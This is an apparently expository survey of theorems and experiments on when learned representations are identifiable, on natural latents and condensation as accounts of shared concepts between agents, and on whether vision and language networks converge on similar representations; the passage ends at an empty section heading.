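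For two latent variables, they proved that ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough to determine the variables, up to order and rescaling, and the graph of what causes what, unless the distributions are finely tuned to each other. For any larger number, their theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each variable, so ten variables need 20 data sets. The learner must know how many latent variables there are and which data sets form a pair, but not which variable each pair affects. The theorem assumes that the observations are a smooth, invertible function of the latent variables and that causal effects along different paths don't cancel out. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) covers the narrower case of linear causal relations, extending an earlier result that needed just one intervention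 per variable.

### Two models with the same predictions

All these theorems compare a learner's variables with the ones that generated the data. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) instead compares two learners with each other, so it doesn't have to assume anything about how the data arose.

Their models turn an input x into a vector f(x) of M numbers and have a vector g(y) for each possible answer y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Many image classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, for which y is the next token.

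**Theorem.** Suppose the probability of each answer given each input is the same in two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′). Suppose also that, for some M pairs of answers, the differences between the two answers' vectors are linearly independent in both models. Then there is an invertible matrix A such that f′(x) = A f(x) for every x.

**Proof.**

1. Take one of the pairs, y₁ and y₂. Both models give the same ratio between the probabilities of y₁ and y₂. The constants that make the probabilities sum to 1 cancel out of this ratio.
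2. Taking logarithms gives (g′(y₁) − g′(y₂))·f′(x) = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x).
3. Do this for all M pairs. Let the differences for the first model be the columns of a matrix L, and those for the second the columns of L′. The M equations become L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x), where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns.
4. The columns are linearly independent, so both matrices are invertible. Therefore f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x), and A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is the same for every x.

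The condition on pairs requires at least M + 1 possible answers. Language models easily have that many. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 tokens, and its vectors have far fewer dimensions. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) studied what happens without this condition. They considered properties such as the step from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest", which is true in some models. They proved that, under suitable conditions, such a property holds either in all models with the same predictions or in none.

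The matrix A can still mix variables, so the theorem allows one network to represent position and brightness separately while another represents only mixtures of them. Both networks could also represent the wrong variables. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes statistical identifiability, which is agreement between training runs, from structural identifiability, which is recovery of the true latent variables. Researchers working on natural latents and condensation also look for conditions under which learners agree. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) connects the representations of ordinary classifiers to the true latent variables, but only under assumptions about how the data arose.

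### Models with almost the same predictions

Real networks never make exactly the same predictions, and the theorem of Roeder and colleagues no longer holds if the predictions differ even slightly. Suppose two models are almost certain that a picture shows a cat. One gives "dog" a probability of one in a million and "lorry" one in a billion, and the other swaps these probabilities. Their predictions are practically identical, but the proof uses the natural logarithm of the ratio between the "dog" and "lorry" probabilities, which is 6.9 in the first model and −6.9 in the second.

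Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, turned this weakness into a theorem. They measure the difference between two models' predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives little weight to improbable answers. However small a divergence we ask for, there are two models at least that close whose representations are far from being linear transformations of each other. The construction works as follows:

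1. In the first model, every answer's vector has the same length ρ, and each input's vector points most nearly towards its most probable answer.
2. The second model rearranges the answers, so that different ones are neighbours, and moves the inputs along with them.
3. As ρ grows, both models become almost certain of the same answers, and the divergence shrinks towards zero. The input vectors don't change, so they remain just as dissimilar.

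In a simulation, increasing ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the similarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, never rose above 0.001. Two models can therefore get arbitrarily close to a perfect training score and still have very different representations.

Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement in networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one network, and between cars and horses in another. The two networks had nearly equal test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but a similarity of only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the simulation because the networks' predictions were not close, with a divergence of about 1.1. The researchers had also limited the representations to two dimensions.

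Two models must have similar representations if they are close enough by a stricter measure of distance. Nielsen and colleagues define one based on how the log-probabilities vary, so that improbable answers count too. If two models are within ε of each other, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions, under some conditions on the variety of inputs and answers. Since the dissimilarity is never more than about 1, this bound is informative for 1,000 dimensions only when ε is below 0.0005. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations.

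Nelson and colleagues allow for small errors from the start, and their results also cover a network's earlier layers. They assume that training fixes the network's outputs, and that the part of the network after a given layer stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Two trained networks then agree at that layer up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). Reducing that error tenfold requires making L about 100 times smaller. If the representation has independent components that aren't normally distributed, linear ICA can then remove most of the remaining rotation.

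To recover the true variables as well, they assume the world itself roughly preserves distances. Sliding a white square across a black background does this, because the number of pixels that change is proportional to how far the square moves. When they applied ICA to ordinary autoencoders, the score for how well each learned variable tracked a single true factor rose from 0.39 to 0.65. Three methods designed for this task scored between 0.54 and 0.59. However, the researchers used the true factors to choose each method's settings, and Locatello and colleagues found it hard to do without this kind of help.

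### Limited data and computing time

Identifiability concerns what the full data distribution determines. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that their method finds the right variables with infinite data if training reaches the best possible solution. Neither condition holds in practice, and the theorem gives no number of examples or training steps that would be enough.

Some newer work does give guarantees for finite numbers of examples. Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, noted that all existing analyses of nonlinear ICA assumed unlimited samples and ideal learners. They derived an error bound that shrinks as 1/√n with n examples. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) improves the rate to 1/n. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 then takes 100 examples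 instead of 10,000. For causal variables, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, give guarantees for finite samples when the number of interventions grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. Each intervention can affect several variables at once, and the learner doesn't need to know which.

A learner can also estimate parameters well when the data do not identify them exactly. *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) proves that exact identifiability fails almost everywhere when the latent variables can have very flexible distributions. But the range of parameters that fit the data equally well shrinks faster than any power of the number of observed variables, so little ambiguity remains when a learner observes many variables.

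Computing time is a separate obstacle. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) considers learners that seek relationships that stay the same across environments. Even when the data determine these relationships, finding them efficiently can be impossible if recovering a certain kind of sparse structure is as hard as researchers believe. Noisy parity appears to present the same obstacle.

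## Theorems on when two agents share concepts

Most identifiability theorems give conditions under which a learner recovers the variables that generated its data. But to translate between two agents' concepts, we only need the concepts to correspond to each other, even if neither agent has recovered the true variables.

John Wentworth, who developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, describes an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are abstractions of this kind, and that many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same ones. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, give the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each hair moves, because noise soon washes out such small effects. Most other animals near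 the cat would need the same summary, whatever their goals. *Natural Abstractions* separates the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that the right mathematical description of these abstractions is information that many parts of the world carry redundantly. The theorems below start from the second claim and derive a limited version of the first.

### Mediation and redundancy

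Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same observations. The observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. Both models give every possible observation the same probability, but they may use different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that the value of Bob's latent variable determines the value of hers, whichever one Bob uses. The answer depends on two conditions:

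- **Mediation.** Given the latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The latent variable therefore explains all the dependence between them.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone determines the value of the latent variable, and so does X₂ alone.

A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions. A shortened example from *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) has an exact one. A fair coin flip determines whether the topic is animals or tools. Each of the two parts of the data is then a word chosen at random from that topic, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. We can infer the topic from either word, and once we know the topic, knowing one word doesn't help us predict the other. The topic is therefore a natural latent.

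Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' variables to mediate. In the example, Bob could use the topic, the topic together with the phase of the moon, or even the first word, X₁. The first word qualifies because once X₁ is known, it provides no further information about X₂. All three determine the topic, as does any other mediator.

**Theorem 1.** If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant, then Λ determines R.

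**Proof.**

1. Since R is redundant, R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.
2. Fix a value of Λ. Then X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. But these two are always equal, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant.
4. R therefore has just one possible value for each value of Λ.

Real variables rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate version. The mediation error is the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known, and the redundancy errors are the average uncertainty about R that remains after seeing X₁ alone or X₂ alone. The argument is similar:

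1. Given Λ, the uncertainty about R consists of what X₁ can reveal about R plus what remains after seeing X₁. The second amount is at most the redundancy error for X₁.
2. What X₁ can reveal about R is at most what it can reveal about X₂, which is the mediation error, plus what it can add about R once X₂ is known. That addition is at most the redundancy error for X₂.
3. The uncertainty about R given Λ is therefore at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors.

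**Theorem 2.** Alice's variable is a function of every mediator Bob could use if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

**Proof.**

1. If Alice's variable is natural, it is redundant. Bob's variable mediates, so by Theorem 1 it determines Alice's.
2. For the converse, suppose that Alice has the guarantee. Bob is free to use X₁ as his variable, so X₁ must determine Alice's variable.
3. Bob is equally free to use X₂, so X₂ must determine it too. Alice's variable is therefore redundant, and it mediates by assumption.

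The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Bob's variable includes the phase of the moon, Alice can't work that out from the topic. But if both variables are natural, each determines the other. A natural latent contains the least information of any mediator and the most of any redundant variable, so Wentworth and Lorell expect capacity-limited systems to represent it. The theorems don't prove this intuition about learners.

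### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error terms in Theorem 1 for a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The parts are two successive batches of 1,000 flips, Λ is the bias, and R is whichever side came up more often in the first batch.

1. Given the bias, all the flips are independent, so the mediation error is zero.
2. The first batch determines R, so its redundancy error is zero as well.
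3. The second batch usually reveals R. If it contains 700 heads, the first almost certainly had a majority of heads too. There is real doubt only when the bias is close to one half. A thousand flips show the bias to within about 0.03, so the doubtful range is about 0.06 wide and the coin falls in it about 6% of the time. The doubt there is roughly one bit, which makes about 0.06 bits on average. The exact figure is 0.058.
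4. The bias therefore determines R to within 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell state their bound with the larger redundancy error counted twice, which gives about 0.12 bits.

R is nearly redundant but mediates badly, so it isn't a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and R accounts for only about 0.9 of them. Even if we know that most flips were heads, the bias could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, so one batch still helps predict the other. The bias itself mediates perfectly, but no finite batch reveals it exactly.

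### Dividing the data into parts

Alice and Bob must agree on what X₁ and X₂ are, and the choice affects which concepts are natural. If each of the 2,000 flips is a separate part, the bias is far from redundant, because a single flip gives little information about it. If the parts are two batches of 1,000 flips, the bias is much closer to redundant. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations in this way, and the grouping often has a physical basis. In a gas at equilibrium, for example, any moderately large region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and regions that are not too close together are roughly independent given the temperature. The temperature is therefore approximately natural over such regions, but a single molecule would give almost no information about it.

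*Condensation & Relevance* (Demski, 2026) describes the assumption as agreement on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. The agents need to agree that these variables exist, but not on everything about them. The assumption seems reasonable for two systems that receive the same camera images. It is harder to justify if the variables are already abstract, such as two people's moods, because then the theorem assumes some of the shared concepts it is meant to explain.

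### Nearly equal predictions

The theorems hold under small errors in mediation and redundancy, but only if both agents make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows what can happen when the predictions differ.

In one example, a channel receives a million random bits. If it works, the output equals the input, and the input is a natural latent. If it is broken, the output is unrelated to the input, so an empty variable is a natural latent because there is no dependence to explain. Alice is almost certain that the channel works and Bob is almost certain that it is broken, but each gives the other possibility a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

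Alice's variable meets the two conditions under her model and Bob's meets them under his, with errors of about a billionth of a bit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction. Yet Alice's variable contains a million bits about the data and Bob's contains none. With a longer channel, the gap between the variables can grow exponentially relative to the divergence. So no theorem can guarantee that a small divergence between two agents' predictions makes their natural latents similar.

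This may not be a defect. One commenter objected that Alice and Bob do live in very different worlds, and that a short scientific paper can also change how its readers think about a large system. Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but it is enough evidence to overturn odds of a quadrillion to one. Still, the example undermines any argument that two AI systems must share concepts because their average prediction errors are close.

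Wentworth and Lorell also found a partial fix. Each agent can construct a latent variable from any distribution by redrawing every part of the data at random, conditional on the other parts. In the channel example, two variables built this way still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the data, but on average Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what a given value implies. A similar bound holds in general, though it weakens as the number of parts grows.

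### How often natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be computed from each part alone and the parts are independent once we know it. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) shows that a little noise can destroy one. Suppose X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy of it. The bit's value is then an exact natural latent. If a fresh random bit replaces the copy 1% of the time, X₁ and X₂ still share 0.955 bits, but every combination of their values is possible. Since X₁ = 0 can occur with either value of X₂, any quantity that can be computed from each part alone must be the same for X₂ = 0 and X₂ = 1. It is therefore constant and carries no information about either bit.

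Three ways of measuring what two variables have in common now give different answers. If the second bit differs from the first 10% of the time, then:

- the largest variable that both sides can compute with certainty contains 0 bits (Peter Gács and János Körner's measure, from 1973);
- the two bits share 0.531 bits of mutual information;
- the simplest variable that explains all the dependence contains 0.873 bits (Aaron Wyner's measure, from 1975).

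The first number is at most the second, the second is at most the third, and an exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal.

Approximate natural latents are more common, but noise also limits how good they can be. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates this limit for two normally distributed measurements. It defines redundancy error as the information the second measurement adds about the latent variable once the first is known, which is never more than the error in Wentworth and Lorell's definition. With a correlation of 0.8, the measurements share 0.74 bits, and a variable that fully explains the correlation must contain at least 1.58 bits. At that minimum, its redundancy error is 0.42 bits for each measurement. A variable that leaves some of the correlation unexplained can bring both the unexplained part and the redundancy error down to 0.16 bits,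 but no variable can bring both below that.

Surprisingly, the redundancy error of a full explanation rises towards half a bit as the correlation between the measurements approaches 1. It disappears only when the measurements are identical. The same half bit appears in the coin example, because the second batch doubles the data and so halves the variance of the best estimate of the bias. Halving the variance adds half a bit of information about the bias, however long the batches are.

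Half a bit may not matter much for a rich concept. A batch of 1,000 flips reveals about 4.4 bits about the coin's bias, and a batch of a million reveals about 9.4 bits, so the half bit that only the other batch could supply becomes relatively small. For observations with many features, *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026) reports that the best shared variable keeps the strongly correlated features and drops the weakly correlated ones entirely. This somewhat supports the idea that shared concepts are distinct instead of blending together.

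Another gap is that Theorem 2 counts a variable as redundant only if the data come close to fixing its value, while an agent's latent variable might include random noise. In a background note to *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell say they thought they had proved that whenever an approximate natural latent with such noise exists, one without it does too, but they later found a fatal flaw in the proof.

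### Criticisms of the hypothesis

Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed this research before the 2025 theorems, and one of their criticisms still applies. The results concern only the information in an abstraction, not how a mind encodes it. For example, if Alice's latent variable is a pair of large primes and Bob's is their product, each determines the other, but computing Alice's from Bob's means factoring the product, which probably can't be done efficiently. A translation between two agents' concepts may therefore exist but take too much computation to use.

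They also argued that several central claims lacked theoretical support. Wentworth largely agreed. He had assumed from experience with physics that information shared across many parts of a system would fit into a small summary, and he conceded that this is arguably false in general. The million-bit channel is an extreme case, since its natural latent is as long as the message. Theorem 2 supplies one of the missing proofs by showing that natural latents guarantee translation, but it doesn't show that they are small or that learners find them.

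The review accepted that it is important to find out whether different systems learn similar abstractions, but doubted that this theoretical approach was a good way to do so. It noted that there had been no major empirical tests almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. The later theorems don't answer that objection, because they prove what follows if two agents have variables of a certain kind, and only experiments can show whether real systems have them.

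### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all the parts, but a concept usually applies to only some observations. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, allows a separate latent variable for every set of observations.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with the analogy of an information desk. The clerks keep their knowledge in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks fetch as little text as possible. Material relevant to several questions should go in its own notebook, because if it were copied into several, clerks would sometimes fetch it twice.

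In the mathematical version, the questions are variables X₁ to Xₙ, called the given variables, and the notebooks are latent variables. Each latent variable Y_S is labeled with the set S of given variables it contributes to, and each given variable must be computable from the latent variables that contribute to it. The conditioned score for a set A of given variables is a sum over every Y_S whose S overlaps A. Each Y_S adds the average number of bits needed to describe it to someone who already knows the latent variables whose labels are larger sets containing S. The score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the variables in A, which is the least information that could specify them. A condensation is perfect if its score equals this minimum for every A.

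For example, suppose twelve points on a map form four clusters of three, and the clusters form two groups of two. The learner knows which points belong together but not where they are. Each group has 16 possible positions (4 bits), each cluster has 8 possible positions within its group (3 bits), and each point has 4 possible positions within its cluster (2 bits). These choices are independent and equally likely, and a point's location reveals the positions of its cluster and group. The learner could store the locations as twelve separate entries of 9 bits each, as one compressed file of 44 bits, or as a hierarchy with a variable for each group, cluster and point.

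| Question | Separate entries | One file | Hierarchy | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point | 9 | 44 | 9 | 9 |
| Two points in the same cluster | 18 | 44 | 11 | 11 |
| Two points in different clusters of one group | 18 | 44 | 14 | 14 |
| Two points in different groups | 18 | 44 | 18 | 18 |
| All twelve points | 108 | 44 | 44 | 44 |

Only the hierarchy is a perfect condensation. The single file is just as short in total, so a learner that cared only about compression would have no reason to prefer the hierarchy. If visitors asked about only one point at a time, separate entries would be just as good, and a learner would have no reason to form the concept of a cluster. The theory therefore depends on questions coming in sets, an assumption Demski finds hard to justify except by the results it makes possible.

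### When condensations agree

Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same given variables correspond to each other. For any set S, the latent variable Y_S and all the latent variables whose sets contain S together determine the matching collection in the other condensation, whichever of the two we start from.

Two learners' individual latent variables don't have to match. One learner might describe a cluster by its position within its group, and another by its position on the whole map. Given the group's position, either description takes 3 bits, so both learners have perfect scores. The position within the group determines the position on the map only when combined with the group's position, so the learners' cluster and group variables match when taken together.

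A condensation is perfect only if each latent variable can be determined from any single observation it contributes to. The latent variables must also satisfy certain independence conditions. For instance, two clusters in the same group must be independent given the group's position.

Not all data allow this, even approximately. Parity is a simple example. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let X₃ be 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Any two of the three variables are independent, so no informative variable can be computed from each of them alone, and a perfect condensation couldn't include any shared variable. It would have to store each bit separately, which takes 3 bits, although 2 bits determine all three variables.

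Eisenstat's more general theorem, often called the objectivity theorem, covers imperfect condensations. For instance, if clusters overlap, we can no longer tell from a point exactly where its cluster is. The score then exceeds the minimum by the uncertainty about the latent variables that remains after seeing the relevant observations. Some information about a concept may also end up in neighbouring concepts, so the theorem compares one learner's concept with a somewhat larger collection of the other's variables and limits how uncertain the concept can be once we know that collection. The bound weakens as the latent variables depart further from the required independences and as the relevant observations leave more uncertainty about them.

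### Natural latents as a special case

Any exact natural latent Λ over X₁ to Xₙ gives a perfect condensation. Let Λ contribute to all the observations, let each Xᵢ also serve as a latent variable that contributes only to itself, and leave the other latent variables empty. Then for any set of questions A:

1. The conditioned score is the entropy of Λ plus the entropy of each Xᵢ in A given Λ.
2. By mediation, these observations are independent given Λ, so the sum equals the joint entropy of Λ and the observations in A.
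3. By redundancy, the observations in A already determine Λ, so this is just the entropy of the observations in A. That is the minimum.

Two natural latents give two perfect condensations. Each latent is assigned to the set of all observations, and no variable is assigned to a larger set, so Eisenstat's theorem implies that the two latents determine each other. Wentworth and Lorell obtained the same agreement result from Theorem 1. If Λ is only approximately natural, the score exceeds the minimum by at most the sum of the mediation and redundancy errors.

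Condensation also covers data without a natural latent. On the map, two points might come from one cluster and a third from the other cluster in the same group. Only the group's position can be computed from each point alone, but it doesn't explain why the first two points are so close together. The three points therefore have no natural latent. The hierarchy uses one variable for the group and another for the cluster. Any two of the three points determine both variables, which is a weaker condition than redundancy. The same construction works for other sets of observations. All the latent variables that contribute to more than one observation in a set form a natural latent in this weaker sense, recoverable from the observations even if one is missing.

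### Structures the theory does not yet cover

Requiring a single observation to determine a latent variable is very strict, so Eisenstat has proposed almost perfect condensation, which requires only that a large enough number of the relevant observations nearly determine it. The latent variables must still have approximately the right independences.

Suppose, for example, that there are ten dice, each with its own unknown bias, and each observation is the sum from rolling two of them once. If every pair produces 100 observations, there are 4,500 in total and each die contributes to 900. A single sum gives little information about either die's bias, but hundreds of sums give a lot. Any two dice share only 100 observations, so the sets of observations they contribute to are easy to tell apart. When the sets are this distinct and the other conditions hold, Eisenstat expects a theorem that matches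 the latent variables of two learners one to one. When the sets are less distinct, it may take a few variables in one model to determine a single variable in the other.

Eisenstat considers the dice artificial and wants more natural examples. One difficulty is that the number of observations can be a poor measure of how informative they are. Many colour samples from one spot in a picture reveal less about the shape of a region than the same number scattered across the picture.

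A harder problem is data in which large and small structures merge into each other. In a picture of a tree, we might want one variable for the tree's overall shape and others for its branches. But if a branch is nearly as large as the tree, we can't expect to recover the tree's shape from observations that leave out that branch.

Random walks have structure at every scale. Suppose a walker takes 1,000 steps, each equally likely to go left or right. One learner might describe the walk by its position at step 500, then at the midpoints of the two halves, and so on. Another might divide it at step 490 or 510. Both descriptions are reasonable, but their variables don't match one to one. If we know the positions at steps 490 and 510, the position at step 500 is typically within two or three steps of the point halfway between them. So we can recover each variable in one description approximately,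 but usually not exactly, from a few variables in the other.

Near its critical temperature, the Ising model of magnets has large regions of matching variables that contain smaller islands, which contain still smaller ones. Physicists describe such systems with coarse-grained variables, which are averages over many small parts. Eisenstat would like the theory to explain how two different choices of these variables relate to each other. Many natural scenes may pose the same problem, so one-to-one agreement between concepts could be too much to expect.

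How almost perfect condensation relates to compression is also unclear. The conditioned score measures the length of the descriptions a learner must read, but the newer conditions have no known connection to any such score. If no connection exists, a preference for short descriptions gives no clear reason to expect learners to find these structures.

The version of the theory that uses actual strings instead of random variables has a different difficulty. A computer needs at least one bit to record a coin flip, even if the coin almost always lands heads. If the given strings are single flips, a learner saves no bits by introducing a variable for the coin's bias. Demski notes that grouping several flips together solves this, as does allowing symbols of different lengths, but has not settled on how best to work out the second option.

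### Finding the shared variables

Neither theory bounds the data or computing time needed to find such latent variables. Both start from a known probability distribution, which a learner would first have to estimate from examples. *Natural Latents* proves that certain variables correspond, and Eisenstat's theory scores a given set of variables, but neither shows that an efficient learner will find them. Neither theory therefore provides the learnability results Kosoy asks for.

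In *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell calculate natural latents with the same construction that redraws each part of the data given the rest. But drawing from the exact conditional distribution can be infeasible for complicated data, even if we know that distribution perfectly. Demski points out that condensation does not measure computation, because it counts only the text that the clerks fetch and not the work they do with it.

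Checking a proposed condensation also takes a lot of computation, because each additional observation doubles the number of sets. Eight words have 255 non-empty sets, and 50 words have about 10¹⁵. Kirchner nevertheless calculated scores for features taken from small language models, including GPT-2, on short passages of text. On the openings of children's stories, features from a sparse autoencoder, a method that looks for rarely active directions in the network, scored better than those from a standard statistical method, and random directions scored worst. On a task that depended on which of 50 words came first, the standard method scored best, because four coarse distinctions give more information about a choice among 50 words than four features that each detect one word. These results suggest that the score can help in choosing how to analyse a network. Kirchner did not test whether two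 good condensations agree on their concepts, but proposes training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing their features.

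## Whether trained networks form the same representations

A network represents each input as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. Two networks trained separately use different internal variables, so researchers can't compare their representations number by number. In most studies, they instead check whether both networks treat the same inputs as similar. If both networks place an image of a cat near one of a dog and far from one of a ship, their representations agree to that extent. This method compares representations as a whole and doesn't show directly whether the networks share a particular concept, such as "dog".

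### Three measures of similarity

To measure neighbour overlap between two networks, we find the k closest inputs to each input in each network and calculate the fraction that the two lists share. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs.

Spanning-tree overlap compares two networks by finding, for each one, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. We can build this tree as Chow and Liu built theirs, but starting with the shortest links instead of the strongest. The score is the fraction of links that appear in both networks' trees.

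Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks using the similarities between inputs in each. For each network, we subtract the average from each feature, then measure the similarity of every pair of inputs by multiplying their values for each feature and adding the products. CKA measures how well the two resulting tables of similarities match, from 0 to 1, ignoring their overall scale.

Suppose two networks each describe five pictures with a single number:

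| | Cat | Dog | Car | Van | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 103 |
| Network 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 100 |

- Neighbour overlap with k = 1 is 1, the highest possible score. In both networks the cat and the dog are nearest to each other, as are the car and the van, and the ship is nearest to the van.
- Spanning-tree overlap is 0.75. Both trees link cat to dog, car to van and van to ship, but the fourth link joins the car to the dog in network 1 and to the cat in network 2.
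- CKA is 0.22. With only one feature, it equals the squared correlation between the two rows. Network 1 mainly separates animals from vehicles, while network 2 mainly separates the ship from everything else.

So the same two networks agree perfectly by one measure and poorly by another. A low score also doesn't prove that two networks contain different information. Roeder and colleagues proved that networks with identical predictions can have representations that differ by a linear map, which can change all three scores.

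### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are different shadows of the same world.

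"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, measuring how much each photograph's 10 nearest neighbours overlapped between models. The representations of models that did well on more of 19 other visual tasks were more similar to one another than those of weaker models were.

Huh and colleagues then compared vision models that received 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with language models that received the captions. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, which means fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement. They had also tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend.

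They support the hypothesis with a proof for an idealised world:

1. The world is a sequence of events, and each event has exactly one picture and one caption.
2. A learner sees two observations and judges whether they occurred close together in time or were drawn independently.
3. The best learner gives two observations a similarity equal to the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance predicts, plus a constant. If snow and skis occur together eight times as often as chance predicts, their similarity is log 8 plus the constant.
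4. Pictures and captions correspond one to one, so two pictures occur together exactly as often as their captions. A learner that sees only pictures and one that sees only captions therefore end up with the same table of similarities, up to a constant.

Real pictures and captions don't correspond one to one. A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, and some sentences, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", are hard to draw. Huh and colleagues suggest that the amount of information shared by two kinds of data limits how far their representations can agree. In line with this, they found that more detailed captions increased the agreement.

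### Correcting for chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons larger networks can appear more similar than they are. CKA gives even unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the number of features relative to the number of inputs. The comparison of vision and language models used up to eight times as many features as inputs. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

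Their correction works as follows:

1. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers.
2. Do this many times and find the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed.
3. Subtract this threshold from the real score, and rescale the result so that perfect agreement is still 1. For example, a score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

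Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Even among close neighbours, however, the networks didn't agree on the distances. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement. Their result removes much of the earlier evidence for global convergence but doesn't rule it out.

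### Larger test sets

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 pictures are the nearest 1%, which can include pictures only loosely related. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) looked for neighbours among up to 15 million pictures and captions. With so many to choose from, both networks find closer matches, but often different ones. Given a photograph of a car, the vision network might find a car in the same pose, while the language network finds a caption that mentions the same model of car.

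For one vision model and one language model, the overlap changed as follows:

| Neighbours compared | Among 1,024 | Among 15 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest one | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Nearest ten | 0.135 | 0.008 |

The few matches between vision and language models that remained in the larger sets were mostly near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove. By contrast, two vision models or two language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in these sets. The overlap between vision and language models also stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% at every set size. They conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. Better language models agreed more with vision models when the comparison used the nearest 1%, but not when it used the ten nearest neighbours among a million.

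The original trend has also weakened for newer language models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 models and found that, among those that do best on reasoning and knowledge tests, higher scores no longer come with closer agreement with vision models. The trend partly continued on two measures of ordinary language prediction.

Koepke and colleagues tested whether the details differ only because captions leave them out, by giving the language models captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions improved agreement with vision models, but only up to 100 to 250 words. The researchers also compared how the networks rank all pairs of pictures by distance. Vision and language models agreed only 51% to 58% as well as two vision models did. On CKA, which depends mostly on a few broad distinctions, they agreed 83% to 92% as well. Language models ranked pictures within a category much as other language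 models did, so these finer distinctions aren't just noise. But Gemini, another AI model, wrote the captions, and even the long ones may have missed visual details.

### Shared links without shared distances

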